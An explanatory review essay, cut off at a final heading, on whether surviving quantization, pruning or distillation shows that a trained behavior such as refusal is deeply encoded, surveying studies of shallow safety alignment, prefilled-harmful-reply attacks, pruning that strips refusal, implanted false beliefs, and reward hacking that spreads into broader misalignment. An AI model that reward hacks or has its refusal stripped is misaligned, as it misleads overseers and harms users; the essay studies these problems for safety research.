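# Compression robustness as a test of how deeply a trained behavior is encoded

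## Trained behaviors, compression, and the question of depth

Compression robustness is how much a language model can be compressed before a given behavior changes by a stated amount. Developers compress models to make them smaller and cheaper to run. In principle, compression can also test how deeply training encoded a behavior, because a behavior that survives heavy compression may be encoded more deeply than one that disappears early. Whether this inference holds depends on how training produced the behavior and how compression changes the network.

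### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses to turn input text into a prediction. Training sets these weights. During pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large collection of text, and an optimization procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error.

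A pretrained or "base" model continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in its training text. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen dataset so that it responds to requests. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, distinguishes two kinds of training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example replies and the model learns to reproduce them. In preference training, developers supply judgments about which of several replies is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a separate reward model on those judgments, then adjusts the language model so that its replies earn higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model.

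Refusal means declining a request that developers trained the model to decline, such as a request for help with a crime. Either kind of fine-tuning can teach it, but the details of the training matter. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways of building preference pairs to teach a small language model to refuse, both with a refusal as the preferred reply. Refusals written by people used wording the model was unlikely to produce, and training on them made it refuse too much and lose earlier abilities. The model learned to refuse without these side effects when the developers used refusals they had prompted it to write itself.

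Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tracked refusal through the training of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published a copy of the model from every stage. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful test requests, an automated judge marked 39.0% of the base model's answers as unsafe. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.0%. DPO then raised the rate and reinforcement learning partly lowered it again, leaving the finished Instruct model at 3.9%. Nearly all of the change therefore came with the first stage of fine-tuning. The other 61% of the base model's answers were not necessarily refusals, since rambling or off-topic text also contains no harmful help.

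Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and moves them. If W_base stands for the weights before fine-tuning and W_tuned for the weights after it, the fine-tuning change is

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base,

with one entry for each weight in the network. Whatever fine-tuning taught the model is in ΔW, though only in combination with W_base, because ΔW alone is not a working network. Researchers can limit this change directly. When Latif and colleagues retrained a different model for safety, they added to every update a term that pulled the weights back toward their starting values, in proportion to how far they had moved.

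Fine-tuning is usually brief compared with pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT models, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3, Türkoğlu lists 4.9 units of computation for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining. Together, the two fine-tuning stages used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. The gap looks narrower for the larger version of Olmo 3, which has 32 billion weights. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report about 47 days for base training, most of it pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, and about 9 days for fine-tuning, including repeated runs to find good settings. Such figures are one reason to suspect that fine-tuning leaves the pretrained network mostly unchanged and adds some new behavior on top. They are not enough to confirm it, because a short training run may still change how a network handles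 many inputs.

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove specific knowledge or abilities from a model. As with refusal, a model that stops answering questions on a subject may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it.

### Three ways to shrink a model

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers commonly release a model at 16 bits per weight, which researchers in this area call full precision. Converting it to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of sixteen possible values. Conversion programs divide the weights into small blocks and fit a separate scale to each, so the available values differ between blocks. The distance between neighboring values in a block is called the rounding step, and a larger step means larger errors.

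Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, defines the rounding error E as the rounded weights minus the original ones. Like ΔW, it has one entry per weight. A person who downloads a quantized chat model therefore runs a network whose weights are

W_base + ΔW + E.

Unlike ΔW, which training selected for its effect on behavior, E was not selected for its effect on refusal. Some methods do try to make E less harmful in general. They run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and use the resulting internal activity to decide which weights to preserve most carefully. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore have quite different rounding errors.

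Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and the share of zeros is the sparsity. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) pruned models to 50% sparsity in *UNICOMP*, a comparison of compression methods. In one variant the zeros could fall anywhere, and in another each group of four weights had to contain two zeros. Pruning is rougher than rounding in one respect, because a pruned weight loses its whole value, whereas rounding changes almost every weight slightly.

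Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student often learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text.

Quantization and pruning leave the mechanism that produced refusal in place, with some of its numbers slightly wrong or missing. Distillation copies behavior into another network, and the student may come to refuse by a different internal route from the teacher's, so a refusal that survives distillation is a different kind of evidence from one that survives quantization or pruning. In practice, developers often combine pruning and distillation. As von Rad and colleagues point out, training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so developers who distill in order to compress often prune the teacher first and then train the pruned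 copy to imitate the original.

### Measuring whether refusal survived

Researchers give the same test prompts to the original model and its compressed copy, then compare the replies. The most obvious measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. Many papers, including *Q-resafe* (2025), call it the attack success rate.

Another language model usually judges whether a reply fulfills a request, and it can make mistakes. Kaya labeled a sample of replies by hand and compared the results with the judge's labels. In one test, which forced the opening words of each reply, the judge labeled 21.1% of replies from the small model Qwen2.5-3B as harmful, while the rate estimated from the human labels was 38.3%. Much of the gap came from replies that began like a refusal, turned toward compliance, and then hit the test's length limit. Models that write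 out their reasoning may give harmful help there even when the final answer is a refusal, so Latif and colleagues judged the reasoning and the final answer separately. They also recorded how often a model gave a final answer, because a missing answer is not a refusal.

A model that refuses everything has a harmful-compliance rate of zero, so evaluations also need to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Test sets for this contain safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it. A fall in harmful compliance may therefore not reflect better judgment. Kaya found one 4-bit model that complied with fewer jailbreak prompts (requests disguised to get around refusal) but also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.

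The third number is general ability. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 downloadable files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Seven of them, all low-bit copies of small models, solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. They didn't crash or refuse, but produced useless text at normal speed. A model in that state will rarely give usable help with a harmful request, so its low harmful-compliance rate is no evidence that its refusal training survived. A multiple-choice knowledge quiz is a weak check of general ability, since von Rad and colleagues found that compression lowers knowledge scores much less than reasoning scores.

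Von Rad and colleagues combine some of these measures into a safety score that averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse, and avoidance of exaggerated refusal. The score is convenient for comparing compression methods, but it loses too much detail for questions about depth, because the average can stay the same while its parts move in opposite directions.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) classifies a compressed model as "hidden-danger" if its quality score drops by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate drops by at least 10. Some models meet this definition, including some with far larger losses of refusal. They are relevant to the question of depth because compression seems to have damaged refusal and left other abilities intact. The quality scores alone cannot confirm this, because they measure a reply's coherence and its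 similarity to a reference text, and a model can lose a good deal of reasoning ability without much change in either.

### Two models that part ways at 4 bits

Developers often evaluate a different version of a model from the one people run. Kaya writes that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, and that whether they still refuse the same requests is "taken on trust." The claim about 4-bit copies is supported by SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a scan of about 175,000 internet-reachable computers running Ollama, which found that 4-bit formats made up 72% of the observed total and 16-bit formats 19%. Computers left open to the internet may not be typical of private machines, though the same memory limits apply to both.

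Download counts give a lower figure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that quantized models' share of downloads among the most popular models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. This count includes image generators, audio models and text classifiers, so it probably understates the share for chat models. It also excludes people who download a full-precision file and quantize it themselves. Three groups that specialize in repackaging other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A third party has therefore often altered the weights between evaluation and use, and Patodiya found no record of a functional test on the download pages or in the files.

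Suppose two chat models each comply with 4% of harmful test requests at full precision. Someone converts both to 4-bit precision with the same program. The first model still complies with about 4% of the harmful requests, but the second now complies with half. Both refuse harmless requests as rarely as before and do just as well on tests of general ability. What can we conclude about how each model learned to refuse?

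One plausible explanation is that refusal became part of how the first model handles requests in general, while the second learned a narrow habit on top of a network that would otherwise comply. But the two models may have differed before refusal training, if pretraining left one of them with weights that rounding distorts more. Or the rounding error, which is different for every model, may have happened to push the second one toward compliance.

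A fairer comparison would start from a single base model and vary only the refusal training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses this design with three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning each in three ways with matched settings: on example replies, on example replies that reason about safety before deciding, and with a preference method. The study examined whether the internal components that carry out refusal differ between methods, but the same models would suit a compression test. Because pretraining is held constant, a gap at 4 bits would have to come from the refusal training. That gap could reflect how thoroughly the training changed the network, or only how a particular ΔW happened to combine with a particular rounding error, and the three behavioral measures do not distinguish between these explanations.

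## What "deeply encoded" can mean

Researchers call a trained behavior deep or shallow based on at least seven different properties, and a behavior can be deep by one measure and shallow by another.

| Sense of depth | A behavior is deep if | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | adding it to the base model takes many bits | length of the shortest program that gives the base model the behavior |
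| Distance | training moved the weights a long way | ‖ΔW‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW |
| Separability (deep means low) | disabling it also damages other abilities | general ability lost when someone disables the behavior by removing weights |
| Stability | small weight changes leave it intact | largest weight change that keeps the behavior within a stated tolerance |
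| Resistance to retraining | further fine-tuning reverses it slowly | fine-tuning steps or examples needed to push it below a stated level |
| Position in the reply | it shapes the whole reply and not only the opening | difference between the tuned and base models' predictions at each token |
| Generality | it appears in situations unlike the training examples | share of such situations in which it appears |

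Compression robustness is closest to stability, because a compression error is itself a change to the weights. Stability may fall off abruptly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) describes earlier work that found a "safety basin", in which a model's safe behavior held fairly steady under small weight changes but collapsed past a threshold. If two models are still inside their basins at 4 bits, a 4-bit test cannot rank their stability.

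### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Most arguments that fine-tuning is superficial are about how much information it adds. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, which holds that nearly all of a model's "knowledge and capabilities" come from pretraining, while later training teaches the model which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human raters found its replies as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time.

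Thirteen of the 1,000 training replies declined a request fully or in part. The finished model responded safely to 80% of the sensitive test prompts, but there were only 30 of them. It responded safely to only 6 of the 10 prompts with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. A base model may also give no harmful help on many requests, as Olmo 3's base model did, so the 13 examples may have contributed less to the 80% than it appears.

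Supporters of the hypothesis also point to how few parameters need to change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion weights to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by training 13 parameters (26 bytes). This worked only with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance, so the size of the update depends on the training method as well as the behavior. Another argument is that a prompt with an explanation and a few worked examples can make a base model follow instructions without changing any weights.

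Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification." They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of math, coding, instruction following and multi-step question answering. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, roughly as a power law. They also sorted the models' mistakes on math and multi-step questions. Improvement in formatting leveled off after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as they added data.

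They also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 math problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K and the math copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the replies to each problem, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24%. This weakens the original evidence, because Zhou and colleagues relied mainly on preference judgments, and a judge's preference for chat-style replies can hide a large gap in ability.

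It is less clear that the steady gains refute the hypothesis. More examples might teach the model new reasoning, or they might help it more reliably use reasoning it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the training method alone is not enough to tell which happened. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behavior it would never have produced on its own, and reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what it could already do.

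### Counting the bits

Part of this dispute comes from words like "knowledge" and "capabilities," which the hypothesis leaves undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a number. In their definition, a task T consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule for scoring an output. A program's score is its average over that distribution. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

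C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

If the program can also read the weights θ of a language model, this becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

A program that solves 90% of grade-school math problems would presumably be very long, but it may need only a few lines if it can call a capable language model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that b bits are enough to bring the model to a score of δ. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then that, for many complex tasks, a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable with a small b and a high δ. The researchers see no principled cutoff for "small," so they report how the score varies with program length.

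No procedure can compute the shortest length in general, so they wrote working programs and measured their lengths. Each program was a Python script plus the data it loaded. Some loaded a compressed prompt, and others loaded compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them. The longest loaded an adapter, a set of extra parameters that modifies the model. The length of a working program is an upper bound on the complexity, because a shorter program may exist. The measured length excludes standard software libraries and the computation used to find the program.

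They tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B after the first stage of pretraining, when the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised it to 78.4%. The larger program is about the size of a single image file, whereas pretraining used terabytes of text. On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Instruction following needed larger programs, with the best scores at slightly over 10 million bits. The smallest program sizes are rough because the script alone takes up thousands of bits.

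These results partly reconcile the two sides. A few hundred bytes can produce a large gain, as Zhou and colleagues would predict, but the last few points can require hundreds of times more bytes, which fits the slow improvement that Raghavendra and colleagues observed.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B before and after post-training, the fine-tuning stages that follow pretraining. Before post-training, Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6%, and 25 million bits to reach its best instruction-following score of 68.5%. SmolLM3 leveled off on GSM8K only at 50 billion bits, about the size of the model itself. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain in either model. On GSM8K, post-training thus cut the required length by a factor of hundreds for Olmo3 7B and millions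 for SmolLM3. Part of this drop may have occurred simply because both models' post-training data included training material for these two tests.

C(T_δ | θ) measures how hard it is to add refusal to a base model, not how hard it would be to remove afterwards. Suppose a one-sentence prompt is enough to make a base model refuse harmful requests, so the complexity of refusal is low. A developer might produce the same behavior through long fine-tuning that spreads it redundantly over many weights, so that no small change removes it. The complexity would still be low, because it depends only on the task and the base model. The opposite can also happen. A large body of new facts takes many bits to teach, but one instruction not to mention them may be enough to hide them.

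Removing refusal also has a complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that makes the tuned model stop refusing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a related use of their framework, to measure how much easier a released model makes an unsafe task. This length would still be a poor guide to whether refusal survives compression, because the shortest program is the most efficient way to remove refusal, while the rounding errors from compression aren't chosen to affect it.

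### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues use "shallow" in a different sense. They call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply. To measure this, they paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared how a chat model and its base model predicted each answer, token by token. At position k they computed

D_KL( π_tuned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) ),

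where x is the request, y_<k is the answer up to that point, and π gives each model's probabilities for the next token. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ. In both the Llama and Gemma models they tested, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

A few tokens can be enough because pretraining has already taught the model how refusals tend to continue. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers began its replies with "I cannot," the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot," to 2.1%. Qi and colleagues present this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, since fine-tuning only has to make a refusing opening likely and the base model can already complete the refusal. The chat models had a matching weakness, often continuing a harmful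 answer when the reply already contained the start of one.

Standard training gives a model little practice at refusing after it has started to give harmful help. People who write example replies do not usually include such reversals. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening. To explain why both supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change early tokens, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the training signal at later positions stays weak throughout training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to the training signal, but emphasizes that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parameters that produce them receive stronger updates.

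Developers can change this pattern. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In one test that started replies with harmful text, harmful compliance fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, while the model's general helpfulness score fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of preference training roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens, and that much of the gain came well past the opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training a model to assess the conversation before it makes a decision. The divergence from the untrained model then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision.

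Position in the reply is a property of the output and is weak evidence about the weights. A refusal that depends entirely on the first token could rely on a handful of weights or on most of the network. The output can also be a poor guide to what the network represents internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn at various points in harmful replies and examined the internal activity there. Signs that the model had detected harm became clearer further into the reply, where ordinary safety training affects the output least.

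### Implanted beliefs

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to define depth more systematically by studying false beliefs. They implanted 24 false facts in a Llama 3 70B model, ranging from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared prompting, direct edits to the weights, and synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated articles and textbook passages that treat the false fact as true.

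*Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* measures three properties of false facts that a model has been trained to believe. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the fact in tasks that only indirectly involve it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven. The second is robustness, or whether the model keeps the belief when it is told to question its beliefs or when a second model argues against it over four turns. The third is whether the model represents the false fact internally like a true one, which the paper tests with probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity.

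Prompted models showed generality, using the false facts widely, but were less robust, often giving them up under pressure. Direct edits did poorly on both measures. Document training did well on both, except with facts that flatly contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the gravity claim would apply the inverse cube law to physics problems, then identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Ordinary probes classed most facts implanted by prompting or documents as true. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may represent a fact differently without disbelieving it, since the generated documents have statistical quirks.

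A model can do well on such behavioral tests of a belief even if the belief fails to guide what it learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives an example involving reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack in training often become misaligned more broadly. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny first trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to reward hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Documents that linked reward hacking to a style of ethical reasoning did shape later learning as intended, perhaps because they created a new association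 instead of having to override an old one. The study covers one model and one training environment. If its explanation is right, refusals may be harder to encode deeply, because refusal training has to override a base model's tendency to comply with requests.

Training a model against a measure of depth also makes the measure harder to trust, as Sutradhar and Roger (2026) warn in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained a model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as true, then used reinforcement learning to stop it from citing the prompt as its source. Its scores on several belief tests rose. As a separate check, they looked for words like "false" in a readout of the model's internal activity and found few. The same problem would affect compression tests. If a developer trains a model specifically to keep refusing after quantization, the fact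 that it still refuses is weaker evidence of any other kind of depth.

### Where the senses come apart

Suppose a model learned both how to refuse and how to comply during pretraining, and a single stored bit decides which it does. Turning refusal on takes one bit of information. That bit governs the response to every harmful request in every setting, yet someone could switch it off without harming anything else. The stability of refusal depends on how training stored the bit. If the bit is the sign of a large weight, 4-bit rounding will probably leave it alone. If it is a tiny offset added to a weight, rounding may erase it. A compression test would distinguish these two versions, even though they behave identically at full precision and hold the same amount of information. No real model is this simple, but the 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained come fairly close for math.

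Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model for a long time to end every reply with a polite closing line. A one-sentence prompt would have had the same effect, but ΔW could become large because training may keep moving weights that have little to do with the closing. Some researchers have compressed ΔW to about one bit per weight, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that this still greatly exceeds the information in the training data. At one bit per weight, ΔW for SmolLM3 would take up 3 billion bits, while their largest fine-tuning dataset took up 30 million. Anyone with the base model, the data and the training script could recreate ΔW, so it cannot contain much more information than the data and the script do. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) found a similar mismatch in a 32-billion-weight model, where a minimal adapter recovered most of the reasoning gains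 of full fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning makes many diffuse changes to the weights. The size of ΔW may still help to predict whether a behavior survives rounding, but it is a poor measure of how much the model learned.

The information sense works poorly for a simple rule applied everywhere. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that a model able to fulfill a harmful request already has the knowledge it needs, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing, along with a few stock refusals. Learning this takes very little information. But when they compared hidden states, the safety-trained models showed a clear preference for refusing in every layer, including the earliest, while in models without safety training the difference was smaller and built up gradually over the first several layers. They also found that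 pruning about 1.3% of a chat model's units removed much of its refusal with little loss of general ability. By these measures, this kind of training affects every layer, but its effect is easy to separate from the rest of the network.

Instead of learning such a rule, a model could memorize 10,000 particular requests to refuse and comply with everything else. The list takes far more bits than the rule, so it is deeper by the information measure, even though rewording a request would get past it. People who ask whether a model's refusal is deep usually have the rule in mind. A compression test could favor either one, depending on how many weights the behavior relies on and how much rounding disturbs those weights.

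## The argument from surviving compression to being deeply encoded

To treat compression robustness as a measure of depth is to rely on something like this argument:

1. Compression disturbs all of a model's behaviors alike.
2. Under an equal disturbance, weakly encoded behaviors fail first.
3. The order in which behaviors fail as compression increases therefore ranks them by depth.
4. A trained behavior that fails before the model's general ability is a superficial patch.

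The ranking would follow from the two claims above. Calling a behavior a patch requires a further assumption, that general ability shows how firmly pretraining encodes things. The argument is appealing partly because the test is practical. Anyone can compress a small open model in minutes and compare its replies before and after, without knowing how the behavior works inside the network.

### What compressed networks lose first

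The evidence behind the argument began with image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each of several sparsity levels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Average accuracy fell only from 76.7% without pruning to 75.9% at 50% sparsity and 72.6% at 90%. But the damage was uneven across categories, with 170 gaining or losing significantly relative to the average at 50% sparsity and 637 at 90%.

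Hooker and colleagues then selected the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. In a study with 85 people, participants marked 44% of these images as requiring a fine distinction, such as rock crab versus fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. They also judged the official label wrong or inadequate about twice as often for these images as for the others. A natural reading is that training encodes typical cases firmly and exceptions weakly, so compression removes the exceptions first. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that compression also changes individual answers in language models, where 5% or more could change even though accuracy usually moved by 2% or less.

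Jin, Clement and colleagues gave the argument its best early support in language models in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023). In their main experiments, they pruned four models of 13 to 33 billion weights and looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value. This limit was 30% on one test and 40% on another when the models had to answer trivia questions from memory, but 50% to 60% when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The models could still learn a simple numerical rule from 32 examples in the prompt at 60% to 70% sparsity.

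Jin and colleagues found that recall of facts also suffers more than learning from context in smaller models that nobody had pruned, so damage from pruning cannot explain the pattern. With a passage in the prompt, an OPT model with 6.7 billion weights came within 5% of the 30-billion version. From memory, even the 13-billion version fell further behind than that. Jin and colleagues conjecture that storing facts takes weights in proportion to the number of facts, while a small, reusable set of weights may be enough for learning from context. If they are right, recall fails first under pruning because it needs more weights, and the order of failure doesn't show that recalled facts are shallow and learning from context is deep.

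### Whether compression treats behaviors alike

Many compression methods preserve some behaviors better than others by design. SparseGPT and Wanda, two common pruning methods, run calibration text through the model and delete the weights whose removal changes each layer's output least on that text. Which behaviors survive therefore depends partly on which ones the text exercised. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) note in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that any lossy compression is relative to a particular dataset and measure of error, and that these implicitly select which abilities to preserve.

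Von Rad and colleagues tested this by changing only the calibration data. LLaMA-3.1-8B solved 76.8% of GSM8K's math problems before pruning. After they pruned it to 50% sparsity using general web text, it solved 36.9%. When they used math and science questions instead, it solved 55% at the same sparsity. Some of this gain may have come from the GSM8K problems in the calibration data. Still, both pruned models came from the same original, so if the drop in accuracy measured how deeply training had encoded arithmetic, it should have been the same for both. The math and science questions did not significantly improve quantized models, so this objection applies mostly to pruning as a test.

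Ordinary web text contains few harmful requests followed by refusals, so calibrating a compression method on it provides little information about which weights refusal depends on. The method may then discard those weights while keeping the ones that produce fluent prose.

The type of compression matters too. When 8-bit quantization and pruning left ImageNet networks with the same average accuracy, quantization significantly affected 119 categories and pruning, at 30% sparsity, affected 68. Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantization spreads its damage more evenly than pruning, but they based this on pruning at 90% sparsity, which affected 637 categories and also reduced average accuracy far more than quantization did.

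The best defense of the premise is a weaker version of it, in which compression need not disturb everything equally as long as different methods break things in the same order. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, tested this on eight models and 16 tasks. They damaged the models in four random ways, such as adding noise to the weights or deleting layers, and with three compression methods. They then fitted the formula

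c = exp(−n · h),

where c is the share of a task's above-chance accuracy that remains, h is the strength of the damage, and n is the fragility of the task. In this picture the damage turns a single dial and each task fails at its own rate. The formula fitted well. Within a model, the order of failure under one kind of random damage correlated with the order under another at a median of 0.90. The order under compression correlated with the order under random damage at 0.875.

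That is considerable support, but it has limits. For GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, the order in one model hardly predicted the order in another (0.095). The shared order also failed to hold for long answers, such as written-out reasoning and code, where only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in it. Multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning. GSM8K answers are long, which may be why calibration data could change that score so much. It is hard to say whether refusal belongs with the short or the long answers, because a refusal may run to several sentences but its first few tokens largely determine the outcome.

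### Close calls

Even if compression disturbed everything equally, a behavior could still fail early because the model scored it only slightly above an alternative. The margin m of a decision is the model's score for what it does minus its score for the best alternative. For refusal, this could be the score for opening with a refusal minus the score for opening with compliance. Compression adds an error to the margin, and the decision flips if the error is large enough to change the margin's sign.

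Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, treat the error as random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The probability of a flip is then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. They developed the formula for reward models, which give each reply a single score, and nearly all the flips they measured fell within two σ of the threshold. It sometimes predicted too few flips in models that judge by generating text. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to refusal when developers round a model's stored intermediate results instead of its weights.

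At the same σ, a behavior with a margin of half a σ flips 31% of the time, and one with a margin of three σ flips about 0.1% of the time. The formula has no term for where or how the network stores a behavior, so the fragile behavior might involve every layer and the sturdy one might depend on a few weights.

Storage does have an indirect effect, through σ. For small errors, the margin changes by approximately

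Σᵢ (∂m/∂wᵢ) Eᵢ,

where Eᵢ is the error in weight i and ∂m/∂wᵢ is the sensitivity of the margin to that weight. If the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation s, then σ is about s‖∇m‖, where ‖∇m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities. The flip rate depends on |m| / (s‖∇m‖). A behavior can be fragile because its margin is small or because its margin is sensitive to the weights, and only sensitivity says anything about how the network stores it. A developer who added a constant push toward refusal would raise the margin on every harmful request and leave the sensitivities as they were. Refusal would then survive more compression without being any better integrated. It would also become more common on harmless requests.

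Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, reached a similar result for classifiers. They derived an upper limit on how much pruning can increase the loss for a group of examples. The limit depends partly on how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, and they bounded that curvature by an expression that includes

f(1 − f) × ‖∇f‖²,

where f is the probability the classifier assigns to one of two answers. The factor f(1 − f) measures closeness to the decision threshold. It is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. The other factor is the sensitivity of the output to the weights. An upper limit does not show how much damage will occur, but experiments on photographs of faces fitted the theory. Heavy pruning left accuracy intact for the largest ethnic group, with 42% of the photographs, and sharply reduced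 it for the smallest, with 7%.

Decisions that were already close before compression may explain much of the early evidence. The unpruned networks of Hooker and colleagues classified only 39.8% of the vulnerable images correctly, compared with 76.8% of the full test set, so those images were hard even before pruning. In language models that call software tools, *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) finds that quantization mostly makes existing errors more frequent and rarely creates new kinds. This would be expected if the small numerical changes from quantization switch the model's choice to an option that already scored almost as high.

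Wang and Bagci found that the average margin in the intact model accounted for a median of 63% of the variation in fragility across tasks, but within a task, a fact's own margin hardly predicted whether it would survive compression (correlations of 0.09 to 0.13). The number of times the answer appeared in a large collection of pretraining text was a somewhat better predictor (0.23 to 0.37), and rare answers failed first even among facts with equal margins. This is the best evidence that survival reflects something about how thoroughly training established a piece of knowledge. But it comes from facts learned in pretraining, and frequency may work differently for a rule that fine-tuning adds later. A fair comparison of two refusal methods would have to match their margins first.

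### An order is not yet a ranking

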